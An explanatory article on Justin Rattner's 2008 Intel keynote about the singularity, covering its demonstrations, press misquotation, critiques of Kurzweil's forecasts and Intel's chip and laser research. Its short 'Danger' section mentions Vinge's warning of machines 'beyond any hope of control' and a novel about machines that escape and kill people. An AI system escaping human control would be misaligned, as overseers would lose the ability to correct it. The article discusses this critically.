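# Justin Rattner's 2008 Intel Developer Forum keynote, "Crossing the Chasm between Humans and Machines"

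## What was the 2008 keynote, and how did Intel present it?

On 21 August 2008, Justin Rattner, the chief technology officer of the chipmaker Intel, gave the closing keynote of the Intel Developer Forum in San Francisco. Intel's *Press Kit* (2008) lists its full title as "Research and Development: Crossing the Chasm between Humans and Machines". In just under an hour, Rattner brought out nine guests, most of them with hardware to show, and presented their work as progress towards the technological singularity, by which he meant the point when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Within a day, news sites were reporting that Intel expected machines to outthink people by 2050, a date that does not appear in Intel's transcript of the talk.

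Rattner earned two degrees at Cornell and worked for Hewlett-Packard and Xerox before joining Intel in 1973, according to the Computer History Museum's *Justin R. Rattner*. Intel made him its first Principal Engineer in 1979 and its fourth Fellow in 1988. He was known for his work on supercomputers. In the mid-1980s, when the fastest machines used a few specialised and very powerful processors, he argued that large numbers of ordinary microprocessors would replace them. "9 out of 10 people in the audience thought I had lost my mind," he recalled in insideHPC's *Interview With An HPC Pioneer* (2009). His forecast came true in 1996, when ASCI Red, a machine of that kind, became the first to pass a trillion arithmetic operations per second on the standard benchmark.

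Rattner became chief technology officer in 2005 or 2006 (the two biographies differ) and also ran Intel's research labs. InternetNews.com's *Intel Sees Fewer Power Cords in Your Future* describes his job as looking 10 to 20 years ahead, past the products already on the way. He stepped down as chief technology officer in 2013 because Intel required corporate officers to be under 65. By then he had taken part in more of the forum's keynotes than any other Intel presenter, according to bit-tech's *Justin Rattner steps down as Intel CTO* (2013).

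The forum was Intel's regular conference for engineers, hardware makers and the press. The 2008 San Francisco edition ran from 19 to 21 August, and its earlier keynotes covered nearer-term topics such as mobile internet devices, television and software. As Tom's Hardware's *IDF 2008* (2008) pointed out, Intel traditionally closed with a visionary talk drawn from its labs, so the audience would not have taken Rattner's keynote for a product plan. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had appeared on the same stage just before him.

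Intel turned 40 that year, and Rattner gave this as his reason for the subject. He told the audience that people might expect a retrospective, but it would be more fun to look 40 years ahead. He had made the same use of the anniversary a month earlier in an interview with Computerworld. The 40-year horizon came from the anniversary, and nobody on stage derived it from an estimate of how long intelligent machines would take to build.

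### The singularity and Moore's law

The idea Rattner took up was more than forty years old. Nine days after the keynote, David Wood traced its history in a blog post, *Anticipating the singularity* (Wood, 2008), beginning with I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at all intellectual activities could design a better machine still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, proposed the name "singularity" in 1993 and expected the technical means for superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which put the event in 2045. Rattner's definition includes the moment when machines overtake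 people but, unlike Good's and Vinge's, leaves out the runaway cycle of machines designing better machines.

Moore's law also dates from 1965, when Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. He later revised the period to about two years, and the law is now usually stated in terms of the number of transistors on a chip. Growth by a constant factor in each equal period is exponential, and forty years at this pace is twenty doublings, or roughly a millionfold increase. Kurzweil treats Moore's law as one of many exponential trends, and Rattner relied on it in his opening minutes. Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) reports that Moore himself argued in an *IEEE Spectrum* article, also in 2008, that the singularity would probably never happen.

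### What happened on stage

AnandTech, a hardware review site, posted minute-by-minute notes from the hall. The order below comes from its time stamps and the introductions in Intel's transcript. The times are approximate because they record when each note was finished.

| Minutes in | Who | From | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ray Kurzweil, on video | Inventor and author | The singularity |
| 7 | Mike Garner | Intel, emerging materials group | Transistors smaller than the next generation |
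| 14 | Brian Koch | New PhD from the University of California, Santa Barbara | Lasers on silicon chips |
| 19 | Jan Rabaey | Professor at the University of California, Berkeley | Radios that share the airwaves |
| 26 | Alanson Sample | Intern at Intel's Seattle lab, graduate student at the University of Washington | Power without wires |
| 30 | Dave Ferguson and Siddhartha Srinivasa | Intel's Pittsburgh lab and Carnegie Mellon University | A household robot |
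| 34 | Joshua Smith | Intel's Seattle lab | A robot hand that senses objects before touching them |
| 40 | Tan Le | President of Emotiv Systems | A headset that picks up electrical signals at the scalp |
| 47 | Jason Campbell | Intel's Pittsburgh lab | Matter that changes shape |
| End | Children, on video | Intel Computer Clubhouse, a programme for young people | The next 40 years |

Five of the nine live guests worked in Intel's own groups, though the Pittsburgh robot team also belonged to Carnegie Mellon, and Smith held an affiliate post at the University of Washington. Koch and Sample were just starting their careers. When Sample introduced himself as an intern, Rattner remarked that this was "becoming the all-intern keynote", which suggests that Koch was one too. Rabaey was an outside academic, and Le headed another company. Le also brought an engineer named Zack, who wore the headset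 and had to concentrate on lifting a virtual bridge in front of an audience he estimated at 4,000. The Intel projects had partners too, and Campbell asked the audience to credit Carnegie Mellon and AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, for much of what he was holding up.

The transcript omits what was said in the videos. This matters most for the first video, in which Kurzweil made the boldest statements of the morning. According to AnandTech's notes, he compared the singularity to a black hole, whose event horizon nobody can see past, and conceded that the software would be harder than the hardware. In *The dawn of intelligent machines*, the BBC's Shiels reported a stronger claim from Kurzweil, that greater-than-human machine intelligence was "not a question of if or when it will happen" and that the real question was what it would take. Rattner then returned, gave his definition,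 and said that the singularity "might be only a few decades away".

Rattner then spent a long time on components, linking the segments neatly enough. Fast transistors need fast signals between them, and wires carrying electrons run hot, so he turned to lasers. A fibre-optic cable is impractical for a phone, so he moved on to radio. Since radio can carry information through the air, he then considered whether power could be sent through the air too. None of this was about intelligence, and Rattner knew it. On page 24 of a 48-page transcript, just after Sample's light bulb had left the stage, he asked, "Wasn't it supposed to be a talk about machine intelligence and human intelligence" coming together somehow? The robots appeared only after that, half an hour in.

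In the second half of the keynote, Rattner presented robots that navigate and grasp as machines becoming "more like humans", and Le's headset as a way "to make humans more like machines". Campbell's shape-changing matter fitted neither description, and Rattner introduced it with Arthur C. Clarke's line about advanced technology and magic. He concluded that Intel was "making steady progress toward Ray Kurzweil's singularity", and that people and machines were moving closer together, "to ultimately reach that point where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence". This conclusion combines a claim about convergence, meaning that people and machines become more alike or communicate better, with a claim that machines will surpass human intelligence. Convergence could continue indefinitely without any machine surpassing anyone, and the demonstrations mostly concerned convergence.

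### What Intel told the press

The press release that Intel (2008) issued the same day presents the topics in a different order. It opens with wireless power, which came fifth on stage, and then covers the shape-changing matter, which came last. Garner's transistors, which Rattner presented as the foundation of everything else, follow in a single paragraph under the heading about computers that change shape. The robots and the headset come next. Koch's laser and Rabaey's radios are missing. The press office may have chosen this order because newspapers are more likely to cover a laptop that charges without a cord than a modulator on a chip.

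Intel's press release mentions neither Kurzweil nor the word "singularity", although Rattner had built the beginning and end of his talk around the singularity. Intel instead put a date in the headline, "Intel CTO Says Gap between Humans, Machines Will Close by 2050", and promised in the first sentence that technology would bring man and machine "much closer together" by that year. The release then quotes Rattner as saying "There is speculation that we may be approaching an inflection point", after which machines "could even overtake humans in their ability to reason". Most of the coverage repeated this quotation.

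The transcript contains neither the date nor the quotation. A film or a slide could have shown the year. The quotation's absence is harder to explain, because Intel presented it as something Rattner said, and the transcript records his remarks from the first "good morning" to the last "See you all in the future". Bicheno (2008), in *Intel demonstrates wireless power*, wrote that Rattner "kicked-off" with the quotation, but in the transcript he begins by thanking people for staying until Thursday.

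The most likely explanation is that somebody wrote the release before the talk. A mistake elsewhere in it also suggests this. Intel named Randy Breen, Emotiv's chief product officer, as the person who joined Rattner on stage, but it was Tan Le according to the transcript, AnandTech and the InternetNews.com reporter. Intel also said the household robot could recognise faces and obey requests as loose as "please clean this mess". On stage it greeted Srinivasa and collected mugs, but nobody gave it such a request. Companies often draft quotations in advance, and the press office did not invent the date, since Rattner had talked about 2050 in the July interview. Still, the sentence is not evidence of what he told the forum.

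The keynote and the press release also differed in what they were certain about. On stage, Rattner said machines would exceed humans but was vague about when, suggesting perhaps a few decades. In the release, Intel said the gap between humans and machines would close by 2050, but only that "there is speculation" about machines overtaking humans. A reporter who combined the two could write that machines will overtake humans by 2050, a forecast that appears in neither.

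### How the wording changed

Shiels opened her BBC report by saying Intel predicted that machines could surpass human intelligence by 2050. Rattner had told her something milder. He thought one of the most likely developments of the next 40 years was that machine and human intelligence would "come much closer together", and he went on to talk about better communication between the two, which again describes convergence. At bit-tech, Smalley (2008), in *Rattner*, used the headline "Machines more intelligent than us by 2050", without the "could". TechRadar's *Robots to be more intelligent than humans in 40 years* (2008) is more modest in its body text, where Intel predicts only that machines "may have the reasoning power of humans".

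The release also affected what reporters left out. Shiels, Bicheno, Smalley, TechRadar, Tom's Hardware and Computerworld (in *Intel sees future with shape-shifting robots, wireless power*) all reprint some or all of the "speculation" quotation, but only Shiels mentions the singularity. Wireless power received a lot of coverage. AFP's *Intel cuts electric cords with wireless power system* (2008) led with it, as did Bicheno and InternetNews.com. The New York Times ran its own story on the Seattle lab's work, noted in UW CSE's *Intel Moves to Free Gadgets of Their Recharging Cords* (2008). This was probably the article Rattner meant when he told Smith on stage that he had read about him in that morning's paper.

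One misquotation made Rattner appear to promise that Intel would build machines more intelligent than humans. He had described the world 40 years on as one "where many people think that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence". IT Pro's *IDF 2008* (2008) quoted him correctly, under a first line claiming that the moment was "not far away". Iain Thomson's report on techpartner.news gave the sentence as "It's in that future that machines from Intel will surpass human intelligence", and TechCentral.ie ran the same text in Ireland as *Intel predicts AI within forty years* (2008). Thomson may have misheard, since "machine intelligence" and "machines from Intel" sound alike in a large hall. But his version also omits "many people think", which showed that Rattner was reporting an opinion.

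The Register's *Intel CTO demos building blocks of shapeshifting robots* erred the other way, putting the singularity "as little as 50 years away". The only mention of fifty years in the transcript is Campbell's old estimate for shape-changing matter, so the figure may have come from there. Small errors were common in accounts of the keynote. The Register gave the speed of Koch's laser as 2.2 gigabits per second, AnandTech gave it as 3.2, and Intel's own transcriber typed "gigabytes" instead of gigabits.

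After the forum, descriptions of Rattner's views continued to lose their hedges. On 29 August, KurzweilAI's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) announced Rattner as a speaker "who thinks the gap between humans and machines will close by 2050". The abstract of *Into the Future*, another public conversation, between Rattner and Greene, repeats the press-release sentence almost word for word, but replaces "There is speculation" with "Rattner believes".

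### Reception

Supporters of the singularity welcomed Rattner's support. CNET's Stephen Shankland had written that Intel made "a lot of bullish statements" and offered its demonstrations as evidence that Kurzweil's singularity was impending. KurzweilAI.net shared his article with its readers, and the blog of the Foresight Institute, a group that promotes nanotechnology, picked it up from there. Jim's post on that blog, *Meme that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence gathers support*, counted Rattner as a supporter. Wood recommended the official video and a slide-by-slide commentary at the website Singularity Hub, but warned that software was the largest unknown.

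The hardware press was less enthusiastic. Tom's Hardware recalled that most of the ideas from earlier closing keynotes had "disappeared and no one really noticed or cared", and found it odd for a company to promote computers that reason better than their buyers. Bicheno observed that MIT researchers had lit a 60-watt bulb wirelessly a year earlier and that little seemed to have changed since. AnandTech's reporters loved the robot arm, which repeatedly grabbed objects and announced that it had them. They were disappointed that the shape-changing matter never changed shape, and called it "more about theory, but still cool theory".

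The Register covered the keynote as if it were a horror film. Its reporter claimed to be amazed that an audience full of PhDs had not run for the doors on hearing that machines would outwit them, and imagined a future in which an Intel-based server farm rules humanity. Despite the jokes, the article is one of the fuller accounts of the morning, and it includes the lasers and radios that Intel's press office had left out.

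## What did Rattner claim about machine intelligence, and does the argument hold?

Rattner made his case for the singularity in the few minutes between Kurzweil's video and the first guest. It takes up less than two pages of the transcript and has three steps:

1. Technology advances exponentially, with Moore's law as the familiar example.
2. Computing hardware can keep up that pace for another 40 years.
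3. Machine intelligence may therefore surpass human intelligence within a few decades.

Rattner said the singularity might be only a few decades away "because technology is advancing" at an exponential rate. He gave no other reason, so it is fair to read him as inferring the timing from the rate of progress.

Rattner's second step was to ask whether silicon could "fuel this exponential growth for 40 years to come", but his answer covered a much shorter time. Intel had got past one obstacle with the chips it was then selling, and the next generation looked on track. Beyond that, he told Garner, "it gets a little bit iffy". Garner had plenty of candidate materials but did not know when the existing kind of transistor would stop shrinking. In a 2011 conversation in Stratnews' *The Future of Chipped Intelligence*, Rattner said that Intel could generally see six to ten years ahead and had never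 been able to see further. This did not worry him, and the industry's record gave him some reason not to worry. But his case for at least 30 of the 40 years relied only on the past trend continuing.

Even if the hardware keeps improving, the third step does not follow, because the first two concern the speed and cost of computing and the third concerns intelligence. Rattner's "might be" makes the conclusion easier to defend only by weakening it, and he had dropped the "might" by his closing remarks.

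### Twenty thousand years of progress

To show how fast exponential growth is, Rattner said that progress in the next 100 years would be "more like progress in the next 20,000 years". The comparison as transcribed makes no sense, since the next 20,000 years include the next 100. He was borrowing from Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which claims that the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate". Kurzweil assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade.

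The sum is easy to check. Call a year of progress at today's rate one unit. After ten years the rate is 2, after twenty it is 4, and after a hundred it is 1,024. Counting every decade at the rate it finishes with gives

10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Counting every decade at the rate it starts with gives

10 × (1 + 2 + ... + 512) = 10,230 years.

If the rate rises smoothly, the answer lies between the two, at about 14,800.

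Kurzweil seems to have used the finishing rates. He also wrote that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years, and the same method gives exactly that, with 20 units for the first decade, 40 for the second, and 40 for the next five years at eight times today's rate, for a total of 100. With smooth growth, 25 years would bring only about 67 units, and reaching 100 would take 30 years. Long Now's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of one of his talks, reports that he equated the next 90 years with 10,000 and the next 100 with 20,000. The finishing rates give 10,220 and 20,460.

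The famous figure is more than a third too high, since its own assumptions give 14,800 years. The error hardly matters, because the lower number would have startled the audience just as much. Kurzweil also believes the doubling time is shrinking, which would push the total back up.

A bigger problem is how to measure progress. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* applies the assumption to the past. Doubling every decade means growth of about 7% a year, and at that rate the ten years from 1992 to 2002 contain as much progress as everything from a million years BC to 1992, which the post treats as a refutation. Kurzweil has a partial defence, because if doublings used to take longer, the distant past contains more progress than this calculation allows. But he still equates the whole twentieth century with about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and it is hard to say what measurement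 could confirm or refute that. His graphs show specific measurable quantities, such as the price of memory or the speed of a processor, rather than progress in general.

The historian Bess, in *Appendix L*, thinks Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. Bess starts from another of Kurzweil's claims, that one doubling will take fourteen years, the next seven, "and so on". If the intervals keep halving, they add up to only 28 years, by which time there would have been infinitely many doublings. Steady doubling every decade never reaches infinity, so the two versions describe different futures.

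Rattner's conclusion didn't depend on any of this. The figure of 20,000 years of progress conveyed a sense of speed, but the calculation doesn't specify what that progress would consist of.

### From faster chips to intelligence

Rattner came close to naming the gap in his argument, which was software. After Garner left the stage, Rattner said that better transistors were fundamental to reaching the singularity, "but just having fast transistors isn't sufficient". He then added high-speed signalling, which is also hardware. Kurzweil had used nearly the same words in 2001, when he called hardware capacity a "necessary but not sufficient condition", but he identified software as the missing part.

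The keynote does not describe software in this sense or explain how a machine would learn. Srinivasa came closest when he said that a household robot needs a deeper understanding of the objects it sees, but nobody explained where that understanding would come from. Rattner also did not say how anyone would measure intelligence, so his audience could not have told whether machines had reached the level he predicted.

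Two months before Rattner's keynote, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on machine intelligence. In Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), the roboticist Rodney Brooks listed four abilities that a generally intelligent machine would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought developing these abilities might take 10 years or 100.

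Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023. The neurobiologist Steven Rose objected in the *Spectrum* report that the brain may also compute at levels above and below the neuron, so its real capacity could be many orders of magnitude greater. Kurzweil's essay contains a good answer to this. Ten doublings of computing power would make up for a thousandfold error, which would take ten years if power doubles annually, as he believed, or twenty at the pace of Moore's law. Even a bad estimate of the brain therefore only delays the date, as long as the growth continues.

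He was less certain about software, and described more than one route. The one he found most compelling was to scan a brain in fine detail, eventually using robots the size of blood cells, and copy its design. Another was to train very large artificial neural networks to understand language, and then have them read all of the world's literature. Rattner didn't mention either route to his audience.

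Wood cited a comparison by Geordie Rose, of the quantum computing company D-Wave, to show how much the choice of software can matter. To factor a 75-digit number, a 2007 supercomputer running a method from 1977 would need ten years, while an Apple II, a home computer from 1977, would need three years with a method from 2007. Factoring is a narrow task, and intelligence may not work the same way. But the example shows why a trend in hardware cannot predict when machines will surpass people. It might happen much later than the trend suggests if nobody finds the right methods, or much earlier if somebody does.

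### Moore's and Nordmann's objections

When *IEEE Spectrum* asked Gordon Moore about the singularity, he answered, "I am a skeptic," and added that he did not think it likely "at least for a long time". This is milder than Stanford's summary, in which he thought it would probably never happen. Moore argued that evolution had given people much more than intellect, such as the ability to manipulate their fingers, and he did not see how machines would close that gap "even if we get them so they're intellectually more capable than humans".

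Moore also admitted that he did not know why he felt this way, and his answer is more of a hunch than an argument. It does not contradict Rattner's conclusion, because Rattner defined the singularity by intelligence alone. Moore was willing to suppose that machines might surpass humans in intelligence, but he doubted that they would match the whole person.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) attacked the first step, that technology in general is accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less change than she had, most of it from computing. The comparison depends on the choice of inventions, and readers replied with long lists of newer ones. Still, it fits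 poorly with Kurzweil's arithmetic. If the rate of progress had always doubled every decade, all the progress from 1880 to 1960 would amount to less than one year at the pace of 2000.

Nordmann's second objection is stronger. He complained that enthusiasts extend the curve for chips indefinitely and then apply it to biology and the study of the mind as well. Moore's law has predicted chips well partly because the industry adopted it as a road map and spent heavily to keep to it. Rattner ran research labs whose job was to make the forecast come true, which gave him some authority on the next few generations of chips, but nobody had such a road map for intelligence.

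He gave the example of devices that read commands from the brain. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute this way, and by 2006 they could send 40. Some forecasters concluded that the method would be as fast as speech by 2020. They had ignored the great concentration that each bit requires, which better electronics don't remove. Zack needed this concentration at the forum, where he strained to lift his virtual bridge.

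In *The singularity*, published in the magazine's October issue, Kurzweil (2008) praised several of the contributors but wished that the editors had found "skeptics who do their homework". He named one critic, John Horgan, a science journalist who had called the singularity a religious vision and who, Kurzweil thought, had cited his books without reading them. Horgan had also listed fields where progress was flat, including nuclear fusion and cancer treatment. Kurzweil came nearer to answering Nordmann's point at a conference that month. According to *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008), he agreed that not every technology grows exponentially, but said that fields do so once they become information sciences, as medicine was beginning to.

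That reply narrows the first step to information technology, where the evidence is good. It does not support the third step, because cheaper information is not the same as intelligence. Vinge conceded in *Spectrum* that using trends for outright forecasts was "asking for embarrassment", and claimed only that they raise the possibility. Rattner's "might be" makes about the same claim.

One well-known objection does not apply to Rattner's claim. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm, argued that exponential growth uses up resources exponentially, so runaway growth in intelligence will never happen. Yet he expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly, which would be the singularity by Rattner's definition.

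### Surpassing people or merging with them

In a July interview with Computerworld, a month before the forum, Rattner predicted that human and machine intelligence would converge, but he did not say that machines would overtake humans. He said he had no doubt that technology would bring "these two unique and distinct forms of intelligence together", and he talked about machines that respond to voice, gesture and touch, about virtual worlds, and about a time when "our thoughts will drive machine behaviour". In August he likewise told the BBC that the two intelligences were coming closer.

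Rattner's boldest date also comes from the interview. The reporter paraphrased him as saying that the lines between human and machine intelligence would begin to blur, perhaps as early as 2012. The article goes on to describe tiny machines that repair organs and unclog arteries, and sensors that drift through the body checking blood sugar. No such machines were clearing arteries in 2012, but the forecast about intelligence is too vague to be proved wrong, because one could say the lines began to blur in any year.

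On the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicts that machine intelligence will match human intelligence and then "soar past it", while tiny robots inside our bodies and brains produce an "intimate merger". The two ideas are connected because, in his account, people avoid being left behind by merging with the machines. Brooks thought a merger was more likely to come before any independent superhuman intelligence.

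Rattner adopted both the claim that humans and machines will converge and the claim that machines will surpass humans, but left out the connection between them. A headset that sends commands to a computer makes its wearer more capable but doesn't make the computer more intelligent. If anything, convergence makes it harder to tell when machines have surpassed humans, because people who think with the help of machines raise the standard that machines have to beat.

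### What Rattner said later

In October 2008 Rattner spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, which seemed a good opportunity to fill the gap. The blogger craschworks (2008), in *Compounded fluffy*, reposted the press release in which the organisers promised that he would "examine the Singularity's plausibility". His talk was titled "Countdown to Singularity". Wood, who was in the audience, reports that Rattner described breakthroughs that would keep Moore's law going until at least 2020, and ideas for extending it further. Rattner also showed slides on digital radios and a world with 7 trillion of them, about a thousand per person. Wood was impressed by his grasp of semiconductors. By Wood's account, the talk was again about the second step.

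The following June, Rattner discussed "Man and Machines" at the Computer History Museum. Rattner and Greene's event notice promised innovations "perhaps sooner than any of us expect!"

By September 2009 Rattner was much more careful. In ABC News' *Exit Brain, Enter Computer* (2009), he said he expected machines to show human-like intelligence in a growing number of areas, particularly perception, though not to the extent that people do. He added that, "assuming all kinds of advances and breakthroughs", it was "not inconceivable" that machines would match human intelligence at some point. The columnist, Michael Malone, counted about six hedges. HPCwire's *Intel CTO* (2009) kept one of them in its headline, "Machines Could Ultimately Match Human Intelligence".

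This version is the easiest to defend. Rattner gave no date, spoke of machines matching people rather than surpassing them as he had in the keynote, and acknowledged that better chips would not be enough. Malone was still doubtful, because the computers of 2009 seemed to him no more "awake and aware" than an old pocket calculator. But his objection was about consciousness, and Rattner had made no claim about that. In the 2011 conversation, Rattner discussed chips, devices and security but not machine intelligence, though the interviewer had asked about the next three to five years.

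### Danger

Rattner repeatedly joked about frightening machines. He said he was not sure he would want the household robot "running around my house", warned Smith that the robot arm would get mad if it did not get its apple, and called the headset "scary". He mentioned Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* to explain shape-changing matter, but did not say that the book is about a swarm of tiny machines that escapes and kills people.

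Nobody in the transcript discusses whether people could control machines more intelligent than themselves. Smith makes the only serious remark about safety when he explains that he programmed the arm to give way as if it had springs, so that people could touch it without being hurt.

At the 2005 forum, Rattner described future devices that would know their users and anticipate their wishes. Intel (2005) quotes him as saying that they should act on our behalf "while doing no harm in the process". He had in mind ordinary harms, such as computer worms and breaches of privacy. He set this condition for fairly modest machines, but in 2008 he described machines that would exceed human intelligence without setting any condition.

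The writers Rattner relied on were less relaxed than he was about control. Vinge warned in his 1993 paper of a runaway "beyond any hope of control", and Kurzweil, an optimist, wrote in 2001 that progress would "literally get out of our control". Rattner's definition left out the runaway cycle, and with it most of the worry about control. He had another chance to discuss risk at the Summit, which was subtitled "Opportunity, Risk, Leadership". Wood's account of his talk there doesn't mention risk, but it is only a short paragraph in a blog post, so it is weak evidence that Rattner left the subject out.

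### Machine intelligence by 2026

Forty years from the keynote is 2048, and with 22 years still to go, machines already do better than most people at a great deal of intellectual work. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tests them on tasks that are largely software problems and measures each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The length of task that the best models could complete half the time rose from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour by March 2025.

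In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold-medal score.

"A few decades" now looks like a cautious estimate for reasoning. Moore's hunch has also held up in a sense, since robots are still worse at using their hands than models are at written tasks.

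Faster hardware explains only part of this. It was necessary, because the neural networks behind these systems learn from enormous quantities of text, and nobody could have afforded the computation in 2008. This approach is close to one that Kurzweil mentioned but ranked below copying the brain. METR found in 2025 that the length of tasks these systems could complete had been doubling about every seven months, while a chip that keeps pace with Moore's law gains only about 22% more transistors in that time. The two quantities are not on the same scale, so they don't give hardware's exact share of the progress, but the gap is far too large for better chips alone to explain. Developers have also bought many more chips and found better ways to train the models.

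## What did Intel show in chips, light, radio and wireless power, and what came of it?

The technologies from the first half hour of the keynote had mixed results. Intel was selling its new transistor within four years and went on to ship millions of lasers of the kind Koch showed. Rabaey's forecast for radios was far too high, and most people still charge their laptops with a cord.

### Transistors beyond 32 nanometres

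A transistor in a processor is a switch in which a voltage on one electrode, the gate, controls whether current can flow through a strip of silicon, the channel. Smaller transistors leak more current. In the 45-nanometre generation that Intel was selling in 2008, the old insulating layer between gate and channel would have been only a few atoms thick, and electrons would have slipped through it. Intel switched to a hafnium-based insulator, which can be thicker without weakening the gate's control. Rattner mentioned this change as the "high-k/metal gate".

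Some current also leaks along a very short channel, even when the switch is off, because the gate covers only the channel's top surface. Garner's next step was the tri-gate transistor, whose channel stands up as a thin fin with the gate wrapped over the top and both sides. This gives the gate more control over the current. Garner promised higher speed, lower power consumption and tighter packing.

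Garner placed compound semiconductors such as indium gallium arsenide next, in which electrons move faster than in silicon. Carbon nanotubes, graphene and devices that represent information by an electron's spin, a magnetic property, instead of its charge were further out. Some of these might have more than two states and so go beyond binary logic. Garner still expected CMOS, the standard way of building chips from silicon transistors, to remain the main technology for many years, with the newer devices added to it. He compared the search for a successor to the situation in the 1940s before physicists invented the transistor.

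He was right about the next step. Intel announced in 2011 that it would use tri-gate transistors at 22 nanometres, the generation straight after 32, and the first processors with them went on sale in 2012. Other manufacturers adopted the same design under the name FinFET. In Intel's newest process, 18A, the gate surrounds the channel completely. (The name suggests 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nanometres, but such names have long since stopped describing the size of anything on the chip.)

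None of the more exotic candidates has replaced silicon in processors. Manufacturers use compound semiconductors in lasers and in the radio amplifiers of phones, but the channels of a processor's transistors are still silicon, sometimes with germanium added. In 2019, a team at MIT built a working 16-bit processor from about 14,000 nanotube transistors, roughly as many transistors as a commercial chip had in the late 1970s. Spin has done better, and several companies sell magnetic memory that uses it to store bits on top of ordinary CMOS circuits, much as Garner expected.

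### Moore's law since 2007

Computerworld reported that Intel had packed 820 million transistors onto a single chip in late 2007. If that number had doubled every two years, there would have been nine doublings by late 2025:

820 million × 2⁹ ≈ 420 billion.

Nvidia's leading AI chip at that time, the Blackwell GB300, had about half as many transistors, or about 207 billion. That estimate is based on Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*, which gives the next chip, Rubin, about 62% more than its predecessor. The GB300's count amounts to eight doublings in 18 years, or one every two and a quarter years. Nvidia announced Rubin soon afterwards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026).

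Each of these Nvidia products joins two pieces of silicon in one package, as did Intel's 820-million-transistor processor, which had 410 million on each piece. The comparison is less fair in that Intel's was a desktop processor, while Nvidia's chips go into data centres at far higher prices. But Apple's M3 Ultra, a desktop chip from early 2025 with 184 billion transistors, gives nearly the same doubling time.

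The starting point makes more difference. Intel had been selling a server processor with 1.72 billion transistors since 2006, and between that processor and the GB300, the transistor count doubled about every 2.8 years. Cerebras sells a processor with 4 trillion transistors, ten times the forecast, but it is the size of a dinner plate and takes up most of a silicon wafer. Moore's law has slowed for more ordinary chips but has not stopped.

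### Intel's place in AI hardware

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and Intel has had little success with its own AI accelerators. Intel (2026) still lists its Gaudi accelerators among its products, but it missed its $500 million sales target for Gaudi in 2024 and decided in 2025 not to sell the planned successor.

Intel has profited from AI mostly through its ordinary server processors, which companies need to run AI agents. Martin (2026), in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*, reports that revenue from Intel's data-centre and AI business rose 78% in a year to $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had already passed $50 billion a quarter in 2025.

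Intel also wants to manufacture chips for other companies, but so far it is mostly its own customer. By Martin's figures, $6.3 billion of the $6.7 billion its factories brought in that quarter came from Intel itself. In November 2026 its chief executive announced the first outside customer for its 18A chip process but did not name it. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, adds that he put the yield at 70% without saying which measure of yield he meant. On the same day Microsoft agreed to use Intel's packaging, which links several pieces of silicon, for chips that Microsoft designs. Intel plans to begin volume production on its next process, 14A, in 2028, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028 as its sales rise*.

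### Lasers on silicon

Rattner turned to light because wires carrying data at high speed get hot, and eventually too few electrons reach the far end for the receiver to detect a signal. Light travels through glass fibre with very little loss, and beams of different wavelengths can share a fibre without interfering.

Silicon can guide light but is very bad at producing it. When an electron in silicon drops to a lower energy, it almost always releases the difference as heat, whereas in indium phosphide it often releases it as light. Intel and the University of California, Santa Barbara, therefore bonded indium phosphide on top of a silicon waveguide, a narrow channel that carries light across the chip. An electric current makes the indium phosphide emit light, which passes into the silicon below.

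A laser also needs mirrors, to send the light back and forth through the glowing material. In the first version, which Intel had shown at an earlier forum, the edges of the silicon served as mirrors, so the laser had to run to the edge and nothing could follow it on the same chip. Koch's version had gratings instead, rows of tiny ridges along the waveguide. Each ridge reflects a little light, and the reflections reinforce one another only when

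wavelength = 2 × refractive index × spacing of the ridges.

The spacing is about 235 nanometres for a refractive index of about 3.3 and light at 1,550 nanometres, a common choice for long-distance fibre. A slightly different spacing gives a different wavelength, so neighbouring lasers can emit different wavelengths. The laser can now be placed anywhere on the chip, next to a modulator that turns its steady beam into data.

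Koch had a laser about a millimetre long running under a microscope. He was switching it directly, without a modulator, probably at 3.2 gigabits per second and not the 2.2 that The Register reported. The team had separately demonstrated a modulator at 40 gigabits per second. Koch proposed to put 25 lasers on a chip, each with its own modulator and wavelength, and combine them in one link:

25 × 40 = 1,000 gigabits per second, or 1 terabit.

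Nobody showed such a link that morning, and Rattner asked Koch to come back when the complete transceiver was ready.

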